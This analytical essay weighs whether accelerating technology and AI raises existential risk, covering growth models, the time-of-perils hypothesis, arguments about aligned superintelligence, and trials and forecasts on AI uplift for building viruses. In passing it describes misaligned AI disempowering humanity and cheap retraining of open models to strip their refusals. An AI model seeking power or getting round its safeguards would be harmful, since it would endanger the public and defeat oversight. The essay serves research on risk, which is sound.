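The argument can fail if protection doesn't speed up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample themselves. Technology grows as (1 + *t*)^*k*, where a larger *k* means faster progress. A safety index, (1 + *t*)^(−2), represents policies and protective tools that reduce the danger as the years pass, however fast technology moves. Multiplying the two gives the hazard rate:

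*δ* = (1 + *t*)^(*k* − 2)

If *k* is below 1, cumulative risk is 1/(1 − *k*). Slow progress, with *k* = 0.25, gives a cumulative risk of 1.33 and a 26% chance of survival. Faster progress, with *k* = 0.5, raises cumulative risk to 2 and lowers the chance of survival to 14%. With still faster progress, at *k* = 1.5, the hazard rate declines every year, but so slowly that cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

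A reader raised a similar problem for AI in the comments on an early draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. The reader cited an argument by Wei Dai, a computer engineer, that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI and receives less effort. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that more people can usefully work in parallel on unsafe AGI than on safe AGI. If either argument is right, slower growth would give safety work more time.

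Governments could also try to change which technologies come first, an approach called differential technological development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than any change in the overall pace. In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann thought useful and harmful techniques were so closely related that attempts to separate them succeeded for only perhaps half a decade. Clancy, who quotes him, replies that a few years could be very valuable if transformative AI is near.

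### Transition risk

The models so far cover state risk. Developing a technology can also bring transition risk, such as the risk that a pathogen escapes during an experiment. The economist Charles Jones models this as Russian roulette. If ten experiments each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving all of them, whether they take a century or a decade. Only skipping some of the experiments would improve the odds.

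Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalize this model by making the hazard rate proportional to *Ȧ*^*ζ*. Russian roulette is the case where *ζ* = 1. If *ζ* = 2, perhaps because hurried laboratories skip precautions, doubling the speed makes the hazard rate four times as high for half as long. Cumulative risk in the example then doubles from 0.20 to 0.40, and the chance of survival falls to 67%.

An ideal planner would respond to the greater danger by spending more on safety. With the parameters of the earlier simulation, a brief acceleration then raises risk only if *ζ* is above 5, provided that safety spending has already begun. But this result depends partly on the assumption that one safety measure can cover any number of experiments at once. That is true of monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, but not of protective equipment, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner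 acknowledge that their formula overstates the effect.

In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage reproduced in *Strategy* (2026), a commentary by the business newsletter 2PM, this rate can be finite if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. To see why, suppose, as an invented example, that *ζ* = 2 and that at today's speed existing technologies contribute 0.20 to cumulative risk and developing new ones contributes 0.05.

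| Speed of progress | Risk from living with technologies | Risk from developing new ones | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 78% |
| Twice today's | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 82% |
| Ten times today's | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 59% |

In the paper's model, doubling the speed of technological progress lowers total risk, but a tenfold increase raises it well above its level at the current speed. 2PM concludes from the paper that caution should mean directing progress rather than slowing it. That doesn't follow, because progress could already be faster than the safest rate, or AI could soon make it so.

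### Clancy's estimate for dangerous biology

Clancy, an economist then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, uses real data to study the narrower question of whether an extra year of science does more good than harm once small groups can engineer deadly viruses. He calls that period the "time of perils", a phrase other writers use for high existential risk of every kind.

The model compares the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year. The pause delays the dangerous period by a year, but it also costs later generations some income and health. These are the main inputs:

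| Input | Clancy's value |
|---|---|
| Start of the dangerous period | About 2038 |
| Time before research benefits the average person worldwide | 74 years: 20 to produce an invention, 54 for it to spread |
| Future income lost because of a one-year pause | 0.25% |
| Share of gains in life expectancy that come from science | 56% |
| Yearly chance that the world changes too much for past trends to be a guide | 2%, including 1.6% for transformative AI |

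He introduces the calculation with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. The child is born just as the danger begins, and each year of danger adds *d* to the child's chance of being killed. If the child is killed, the grandchild may never be born, so an extra year of science brings an expected loss of 2*d* lives. The benefits arrive late and go only to the grandchild, whose lifetime welfare rises by about 0.125% through income and 0.261% through longer life. The expected loss equals the benefits when *d* is about 0.2% a year.

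The complete model gives a break-even value of 0.1545% a year, and a version with a more realistic account of health gives 0.1315%. Clancy compares these values with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists debated with superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting shorter-term events. He infers an increase in yearly mortality of 0.0021% from the superforecasters' answers and 0.0385% from the specialists'. Even the specialists' figure would have to be more than three times as high before science did more harm than good.

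This margin disappears once he includes extinction. The specialists' answers imply a yearly extinction risk of about 0.023% from engineered pathogens. With that risk, the realistic version favours pausing science if the long-term future is worth more than 95 years of the present world's welfare, a condition that anyone who hopes for thousands more years of civilization would accept. The superforecasters' answers imply a yearly risk of only 0.00016%, which raises the threshold to about 19,000 years. Only 14 of the specialists worked on biosecurity, so the choice between the two estimates depends heavily on a very small group.

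Clancy's model and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's can give different answers about acceleration even when they start from the same level of danger. In Clancy's main version, science brings the start of the dangerous period closer but doesn't affect its end, which has a 2% chance of coming each year, so an additional year of science adds a year of exposure. In the simple growth model, progress brings both the start and the end closer, which shortens the period. Clancy recognizes that science might eventually reduce the danger, in which case it could make sense to hurry through the period. He also measures welfare with a logarithmic function, equivalent to *γ* = 1, a value at which Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner would not spend enough on safety to prevent eventual catastrophe.

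AI could weaken or strengthen the case for pausing science. Clancy notes that if the necessary biological knowledge is already published and AI will soon help attackers use it, a pause would sacrifice the benefits of science without delaying the danger. But if AI will later supply good defences, faster biology now could give terrorists new weapons before those defences exist.

### A century of progress in a decade

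In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Once AI systems can do the work of researchers, companies can run many copies of them and keep improving them, so total research effort could grow far faster than the number of human scientists ever has. They expect this acceleration to be uneven. Software can improve as quickly as computers allow, but clinical trials and construction take longer, and human institutions would probably lag further behind.

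If the events of the past century had happened ten times as fast, the three years between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima would have lasted less than four months. President Kennedy and his advisers would have had little more than a day, instead of thirteen, to resolve the Cuban missile crisis. Even at the actual pace, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took until 1963, eighteen years after the first nuclear test, to agree to stop testing in the atmosphere.

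Changing the earlier ten-level example shows how much this lag could matter. Suppose that each new level of technology adds a hazard of 0.2% a year until institutions adapt to it, and that they adapt to one level per decade, in order. At the normal pace, each level is dangerous for ten years, so cumulative risk is again 0.20. If technology and institutions both move ten times as fast, cumulative risk falls to 0.02 and the chance of survival rises to 98%.

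If institutions keep adapting at their old pace, unsolved dangers accumulate. The tenth level arrives after nine years, but institutions don't adapt to it until year 100. Cumulative risk is 1.01, and the chance of survival is 36%. To keep cumulative risk at its original 0.20, institutions would have to adapt almost four times as fast as before. The figures are invented, but they show that risk can rise even if institutions get no worse at anything, because technology now advances faster than they adapt.

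### How much AI was speeding up research in 2026

The laboratories' own measurements show rapid change in AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings made by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully needed human help.

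The speedup from AI depends on both the share of the work it does and how long people take to do the rest. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people took as long as before on the other 74%, research would proceed at most 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be higher if AI also helps with the work that people lead, or lower if people spend much of their time checking its results.

Independent evidence points to bottlenecks of this kind. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match.

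None of these studies measured anything close to a century's progress in a decade. They cover software and AI research, where experiments are quick and cheap. Faster work in those fields is weak evidence of how soon a country could approve a vaccine or negotiate a treaty, and so of whether protection is keeping up.

### The assumptions that decide the sign

Whether faster progress raises or lowers total risk depends on a few assumptions, and the models differ mainly in which of them they adopt.

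| Assumption about | Faster progress tends to lower total risk if | It tends to raise total risk if |
|---|---|---|
| The end of the dangerous period | Technology or wealth brings it closer | It comes at a time that progress doesn't affect |
| Safeguards | They improve as quickly as the dangers | They improve at a fixed pace |
| The source of danger | It lies mostly in technologies that already exist | It lies mostly in developing new ones, and haste makes that more dangerous |
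| Government policy | Richer societies pay much more for safety | Countries leave the cost to one another |

The models can't establish which column is correct. Economists can estimate *γ* from ordinary choices about work, saving and insurance, but nobody knows whether people value protection against extinction in the same way. There is even less evidence about *ζ*, because no experiment has ever caused an existential catastrophe. Safeguards are easier to study. Researchers can measure how long it takes to develop a vaccine, fix a software vulnerability or write a safety rule, and whether AI is shortening those times as much as it shortens the time needed to create new dangers.

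Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is strongest for a balanced acceleration, in which every technology and safeguard arrives sooner by the same proportion. AI seems unlikely to speed everything up so evenly. The result does show that slowing all technology could backfire, because delaying safeguards would leave the world exposed to existing dangers for longer. The result gives much less support to speeding up AI research while vaccine trials, arms control and regulation continue at their present pace.

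## Whether aligned superintelligence could end the period of high risk

Faster progress lowers total risk in the growth models only if the dangerous period eventually ends. Some philosophers and AI researchers think aligned superintelligence would end that period. An aligned system reliably does what the people entitled to direct it intend. They hope such a superintelligence would bring existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low.

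### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan named the period of high risk the "time of perils" in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He imagined that intelligent life on many planets discovers science and soon gains the power to destroy itself. Some civilizations limit what they allow themselves to do and survive, and the rest die out. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if people acted wisely over the next few centuries. Ord calls the period the Precipice and dates it from the first atomic test in 1945. He thinks it can last a few centuries at most, because humanity would not survive such high risk for longer.

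The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through this period. The predicted fall needs its own argument. People who think risk is high usually blame new technology. As Thorstad points out in *High risk, low reward*, future technology will probably be far more powerful than today's, so the same reasoning would suggest that risk will keep rising.

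### Why the value of reducing risk depends on the hypothesis

Many writers on existential risk claim that even a small reduction in risk has astronomical value, because it might save an immense future. Thorstad tests this claim with a model from Ord. In it, each century of human life is worth *v*, and every century has the same risk of extinction, *r*. A project reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged.

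If humanity survives this century, it gains the value of the century and a chance of all the later ones:

*v* + *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*/*r*

The project raises the probability of survival by *fr*, so its value is

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

If every century carries the same risk, halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, but survival is worth only five centuries because another catastrophe is likely to follow soon. Halving a 2% risk raises the chance by one point, and survival is worth fifty centuries. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth just one century, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

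Thorstad finds that more generous assumptions don't add much to the value of reducing risk while risk stays high. If the value of a century grew with the square of time, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% would be worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. With no growth in value, making the same cut in this and every later century would be worth about 0.56 of the present century.

The result changes if risk later falls. The table gives Thorstad's values, in centuries, for a project that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, assuming the risk is 20% per century until the dangerous period ends.

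| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Reducing existential risk is worth a great deal only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending heavily on survival makes sense if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

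The project can be valuable even if the best case is unlikely. Someone who gave the best case a 10% probability and counted every other outcome as worthless would still value the project at 16 centuries. But reaching the best case, in the bottom row, would require eliminating nearly all the risk that people create, because natural risks alone come to about 0.01% a century on Ord's figures.

Thorstad considers three common arguments that risk will fall this far, and finds each too weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad replies that they don't explain why this should happen soon or how much it would help. He argues that uniting the world would have a limited effect, because the largest countries already contain a large share of its people. India and China each have over 15%, so a united world would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either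 country does, and less than seven times as much reason to reduce the risk. He also doubts the Kuznets curve of risk, partly because safety research can itself be dangerous. For example, a technology that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also direct them towards it.

The third argument is that people will settle other planets. This would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these account for very little of Ord's estimate of total existential risk, and an engineered pathogen or a hostile AI could probably follow people to Mars. Settlements around other stars might have years of warning, but Thorstad doesn't expect such settlements for many millennia.

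He deliberately leaves out AI. In a footnote he mentions that AI could end the time of perils, for instance by placing civilization under a single entity that can manage every existential risk, but says the questions this raises are too difficult to settle in one paper. His doubts about the hypothesis therefore apply only to versions that don't rely on AI.

### The AI argument in 18 premises

In *Charting the precipice* (2023), David Bernard of the research organization Rethink Priorities addressed the missing argument and divided it into 18 premises. The first five come from Joe Carlsmith's analysis of power-seeking AI systems.

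1. Companies will be able to build, at an affordable price, AI systems that make plans, pursue goals and understand their strategic position.
2. Companies and governments will have strong incentives to deploy these systems.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones.
4. There is a significant chance that someone will deploy misaligned AI that seeks power.
5. Such a system could permanently disempower all of humanity.
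6. Other risks, such as engineered pandemics, are large enough to matter but won't certainly destroy humanity before aligned AI arrives.
7. Aligned AI will be capable enough to solve the other existential risks. It must come close to eliminating them, which may be far harder than reducing them. With engineered pathogens, either defences must keep up with weapons or AI must stop people from using the weapons. Supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts may be impossible to prevent, and war between great powers may be harder still. Developers might also have to accept less capable systems to keep them aligned.
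8. Aligned AI will also eliminate the risk from misaligned AI, including systems that somebody builds later. People may have to give up some freedoms for this protection.
9. Aligned AI will stay aligned indefinitely. Outsiders must never corrupt it, and its goals must not drift away from humanity's as new versions replace old ones.
10. No bad actor will ever control an AI that simply does what its developers want. Terrorists could use such a system to kill, and others could use it to take a larger share of the world's wealth and power.
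11. No unknown danger will destroy humanity first. People or their AI systems must recognize every existential risk in time to deal with it, including risks from technologies that nobody has yet imagined.
12. Aligned AI will create a great deal of value, for example by making space settlement possible.
13. The lives of future people, or of their descendants, will be good.
14. The lives of animals will not be too bad.
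15. Digital minds will matter morally, and their lives will not be too bad either.
16. Humanity will not encounter aliens.
17. Value adds up across lives, so more good lives make the world better.
18. Future lives count for almost as much as present ones, or at least don't count for less and less the later they occur.

Rethink Priorities shows how quickly a conclusion can become improbable as the number of premises it needs grows, without estimating the probability of each premise. If the argument needed all 18 premises, and they were independent, 75% confidence in each would give the conclusion a probability of 0.56%. At 50% confidence, it would be 0.00038%. Bernard warns against taking these figures seriously. Almost any claim looks unlikely if it is divided into enough steps, some of the premises may be unnecessary, and many are correlated. For instance, an AI that could prevent engineered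 pandemics could probably also stop people from building misaligned AI.

Many of the premises concern how good or important the future would be, which does not affect whether AI would make humanity safe. If people build an aligned superintelligence, the claim about safety depends mainly on premises 7 to 11. If those five are independent, 75% confidence in each gives a probability of 24%, and 90% confidence gives 59%. Existential security through AI is therefore much more plausible than the full argument, but still far from certain.

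### Five possible routes to existential security

Better defences would require the least political change. Cheap sensors could detect new pathogens, air filters and quickly developed vaccines could stop them from spreading, and food produced without sunlight could feed people after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption. A government can build most of these defences without a rival's consent, although poorer countries would need help to pay for them. Missile defence is an exception, because a nuclear power that expects to lose its ability to retaliate might strike first. This approach would also fail if someone developed a weapon that nobody knew how to stop.

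AI could search equipment orders, laboratory records and computer use for signs of dangerous projects before they succeed. This would help against biological weapons, secret nuclear programmes and misaligned AI, but not against natural risks. Governments would have to let inspectors, or inspecting machines, into private companies and military sites. A single powerful country could undermine the arrangement by refusing.

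Two governments may both want to disarm but fail to agree because neither trusts the other to comply. AI could monitor both sides, report violations and, if the parties agreed, impose penalties automatically. Such agreements could reduce the risk of great-power war, arms races and uncontrolled emissions. Rethink Priorities draws here on *AGI and Lock-In*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, which argues that institutions run by AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer, because exact copies of software make it possible to find and correct errors. For a treaty to last that long, states would have to give up the power to leave it, which would be a very large political sacrifice.

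Superintelligent advisers might also help leaders make wiser decisions by predicting the consequences of a policy, finding compromises and noticing dangers that people had missed. This is the only route that could, in principle, reduce every kind of existential risk, including unforeseen ones. But leaders would have to follow advice that conflicted with their own interests, and Thorstad expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are. Even if an AI adviser told voters what a policy would do to later generations, they might still prefer lower taxes now.

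AI might also make it cheaper to settle other planets and keep the settlements running. As Thorstad argues, settlement would help mainly with natural risks and damage to the Earth's environment. It would need public money for many decades and rules against weapons in space, and he notes that some writers expect it to increase existential risk by contributing to military conflict.

Ord's figures suggest that defences against known dangers would not be enough for existential security. Even if AI removed all the risk from AI itself, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, his estimates for unforeseen and other human-caused risks would still add up to about 5% a century, five times the highest later risk in Thorstad's table. Humanity would also need ways to find and control new dangers as they appeared, and those are the routes that demand the most from governments.

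### Cheap means of mass destruction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are technologies that bring both benefits and harms, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet* describes his main thought experiment, in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and an electric current. Real nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to obtain, but nobody knew they would until physicists did the research.

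*The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom* quotes Bostrom's hypothesis that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes, countries can't reliably solve problems that need worldwide cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would use a weapon of mass destruction if they had one.

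Superintelligence could make such a world more dangerous by speeding up invention and reducing the skill an attacker needs. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, uses the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. It had more than 10,000 members by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists, and its leaders wanted to end the world. Police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, but the cult's attacks killed only dozens. An AI adviser might have supplied the skill the cult lacked.

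Bostrom's hypothesis also covers disasters less severe than existential catastrophe. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on his paper, quotes his threshold for devastation, which is the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from many disasters of that size, so the hypothesis could be true even if no invention ever threatened human survival.

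The best reply to the argument is that societies have repeatedly adapted to new weapons. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) accepts that violence has fallen over the past four centuries while science has given individuals much more power, probably because laws, norms and institutions improved. Governments can restrict dangerous materials, companies can screen DNA orders, and defenders would have superintelligence too. Several researchers who had been working towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of normal molecules, also voluntarily and publicly abandoned the work because the human immune system might not recognize the bacteria.

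That example is encouraging, but few laboratories could attempt such work. Voluntary restraint would be much less reliable if thousands of people could do the work with an AI's help. Gradual adaptation also depends on some warning of new dangers, which experts may fail to give. Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert and the senior American military officer of the Second World War, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

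### Many competing systems

Even perfectly aligned AI may not end the period of high risk, because it would still serve particular people or organizations. Nielsen argues that unless one organization becomes totally dominant, several will build superintelligence, and their aims will conflict. Armed forces and intelligence agencies will want systems without the restrictions that companies put on consumer products. Each of these systems could be aligned with its owners and still help start a war, as soldiers who obey orders can.

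An optimist can answer that rivals with very capable advisers would have more to gain from peace and be better at finding terms that both sides preferred to fighting. Competition would also prevent any one owner from taking over the world. States with conflicting interests have avoided nuclear war since 1945, although that record is short and involves few nuclear powers. A world with thousands of powerful groups would be harder to keep stable because any one of them could start a disaster, so the optimist's argument is much stronger if only a few governments can afford the most capable systems.

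### Surveillance and permanent tyranny

Bostrom thinks stabilizing a vulnerable world would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance. AI could make both practical, since it could watch everyone more cheaply than any human police force could. But a government with that power might become impossible to remove, and a permanent tyranny is itself an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom's defenders say critics often overstate his position. According to a comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, he considers mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious person could cause a pandemic that kills billions. He also discusses its drawbacks and says the case for it is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable. In other cases, controls on a few essential materials might be enough. AI could also make surveillance less intrusive by examining data automatically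 and showing officials only evidence of a weapon.

Whether surveillance reduces existential risk depends on how often a devastated world would recover. As an invented example, suppose that without surveillance there is a 10% chance that a weapon devastates the world, and that one such devastation in ten would be permanent. Surveillance that always worked would reduce existential risk by one percentage point. If it also had a 2% chance of creating a permanent tyranny, it would increase existential risk overall, though it might still save billions of lives.

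### Why alignment does not remove dangerous knowledge

Nielsen mainly argues that the danger comes from the power that superintelligence gives, whoever or whatever controls it. Deep understanding of nature can be used for good or harm. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons, and physicists could not have had one set of consequences without the other. An AI with enough understanding of biology to cure most diseases would also have enough to create terrible ones.

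Developers can train a system to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen thinks this protection is unstable. Understanding nature is a clear goal that anyone can pursue, whereas people disagree about which truths an AI should withhold. Others can build systems without those limits or remove them from existing ones. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining an openly available model to give much more help with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars.

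Nielsen worries most about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let an ordinary person do catastrophic damage. Whether a recipe works depends partly on the defences people already have. A virus is harmless to a population with immunity, and a missile is less dangerous if a working shield already exists. But some recipes might defeat every possible defence. Nielsen gives self-replicating machines that consume the environment as a plausible example, and thinks the only protection might be never to develop the science behind them.

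He adds that alignment research can bring this danger closer by making AI more attractive to customers. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It made ChatGPT polite enough for the public, and ChatGPT's success helped start the race to build superintelligence.

The strongest reply is that without alignment, humanity would face both problems, since a hostile superintelligence would have the same dangerous knowledge and no reason to withhold it. Nielsen accepts that control over superintelligence may well help. But he believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, because their work speeds up dangerous capabilities without making society better able to handle them. An optimist can also reply that the first aligned systems might help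 build defences before others caught up. This depends on how long their lead is and whether defences are possible at all.

There is very little direct evidence that undiscovered recipes for ruin exist. Nielsen acknowledges that nobody can give a convincing example of one that takes superhuman intelligence to discover, because if people can describe a route to catastrophe in detail today, finding it doesn't require superhuman intelligence. He relies partly on the intuition of scientists who have seen how much unexpected power nature contains. That intuition is a reason for caution, but we can't infer from it how probable such discoveries are.

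### The premises on which the two sides part

Nielsen is willing to suppose that researchers will succeed in aligning superintelligence. He disagrees with the optimists mainly about premises 7 and 11, which say that AI can control every other danger, including those nobody has foreseen. The optimists expect defenders to win because nearly everyone wants to survive, which would give defenders far more computers, money and laboratories than attackers. Nielsen thinks some attacks may be so cheap and so hard to stop that this advantage would not matter.

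They also disagree about premise 8, that aligned AI can stop misaligned systems, and premise 10, that bad actors will never control aligned AI. One dominant system could make premise 8 easier to satisfy, because nobody else could build a rival. But it would give whoever controlled it enormous power, and a single theft, coup or gradual change in its goals could be irreversible. With many systems, one failure would be less likely to affect the whole world permanently, but there would be far more chances for someone to misuse one.

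As a possible compromise, several governments could jointly control the most powerful systems, with each able to stop the others from misusing them. They would have to agree on this before any of them gained a decisive lead, because a government with such a lead would have much less reason to share control.

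## Experiments and forecasts on AI and engineered pandemics

Researchers can test part of Nielsen's worry about cheap and dangerous recipes by measuring uplift, which is how much access to AI raises a person's success at a task. Most of this work concerns viruses, because Ord and many others rank engineered pandemics among the largest existential risks.

By early 2025, language models were outscoring specialists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, Luca Righetti notes in a 2026 post for METR, an organization that tests AI models. The tests didn't measure whether a beginner could do the lab work with a model's help.

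### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. The control group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

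The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the methods. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the language-model group did (5.2%), compared with five in the control group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The language-model group did better on other measures. On the easiest core task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and the language-model group succeeded about six days sooner. More of its members also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate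 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, so the models may have been more useful for starting tasks than for finishing them.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with access to language models came to think the models were less useful, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

### What nine successes can exclude

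Only nine people completed the core sequence. Two more successes in the language-model group would have raised its success rate to 7.8%, above the other group's 6.6%. The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with language models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%.

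The trial by Hong and colleagues counts against a very large effect. They had planned it assuming that models would raise the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%. But so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that language models made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the language models helped at all. This estimate draws on many more successes than the main result, but it is weaker evidence in another way, because the researchers chose the analysis after they knew how few people had finished.

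The trial's results could overstate or understate what people can do with a language model's help. Participants received their materials and equipment and did each task separately, so completing the sequence didn't show that they could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project. But they had only four hours' training in using the models, and 40% of the language-model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so more practised users might have got more help.

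### Better models, but no second trial

The trial's models are now more than a year old, and some evidence suggests that their age matters. Many people attributed the result to the participants' lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from experience. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given them wrong advice, and that newer models gave more accurate advice. Better models could remove the problem of wrong advice, but not the lack of practical skill.

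Language models already help beginners a great deal with tasks done entirely at a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026, beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. Models can also do some of the work themselves. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that combine biology and software, leading models matched or exceeded human experts, and one model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully. Robots could eventually make up for the manual skill that beginners lack, although the robot carried out only one routine procedure, and making a virus is much harder.

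No team appears to have repeated the laboratory trial with 2026 models. Righetti, who helped run it, would like a new trial every six months. The first cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four new leading models while it was under way.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

A trial can't show how often anyone would use such skills to cause an epidemic, so researchers have asked forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

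The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over a decade, those rates add up to about 3% and 14%. The paper *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent didn't expect models to match the virologists until after 2030. The Institute, working with the biosecurity organization SecureBio, tested o3 and found that it had already done so.

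Experts also thought safeguards would work well. The median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a known virus. It fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The lower figure is a judgement about policies that nobody had yet tried together. It also depends on the most capable models not being available to download, because anyone who can download a model can retrain it cheaply, as Esvelt found.

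In a follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters who didn't yet know the trial's results to predict them. Most expected beginners to do better than they did, and language models to help much more than they did.

| Median forecast of people completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
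|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists were furthest out, although there were only 17 of them. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change is small compared with the spread of the original forecasts, a quarter of which were at or below 0.005% and another quarter at or above 1%.

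The forecasters also said that their median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with language models and 5% without. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would thus only roughly double the forecast. One likely reason is that the question covered both attacks and laboratory accidents, which have little to do with beginners' skills.

These forecasters gave their starting estimate of 0.3% after o3 had passed the virology test, and their question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The earlier experts had said that passing the test would mean a risk of 1.5%. The panels were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people were less alarmed by the test result once it had happened than when it was hypothetical.

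### Turning test results into expected deaths

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk of an attack by one person or a very small group in stages. He starts with the number of people at each level of training, then estimates the share who could make a virus, the share whom the authorities or other obstacles would stop, and the share who would try in a given year. Finally, he puts the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic at about 20%, and the number of deaths if it does at about 2.5 million. His evidence includes past bioterrorism cases, comparable events in other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey.

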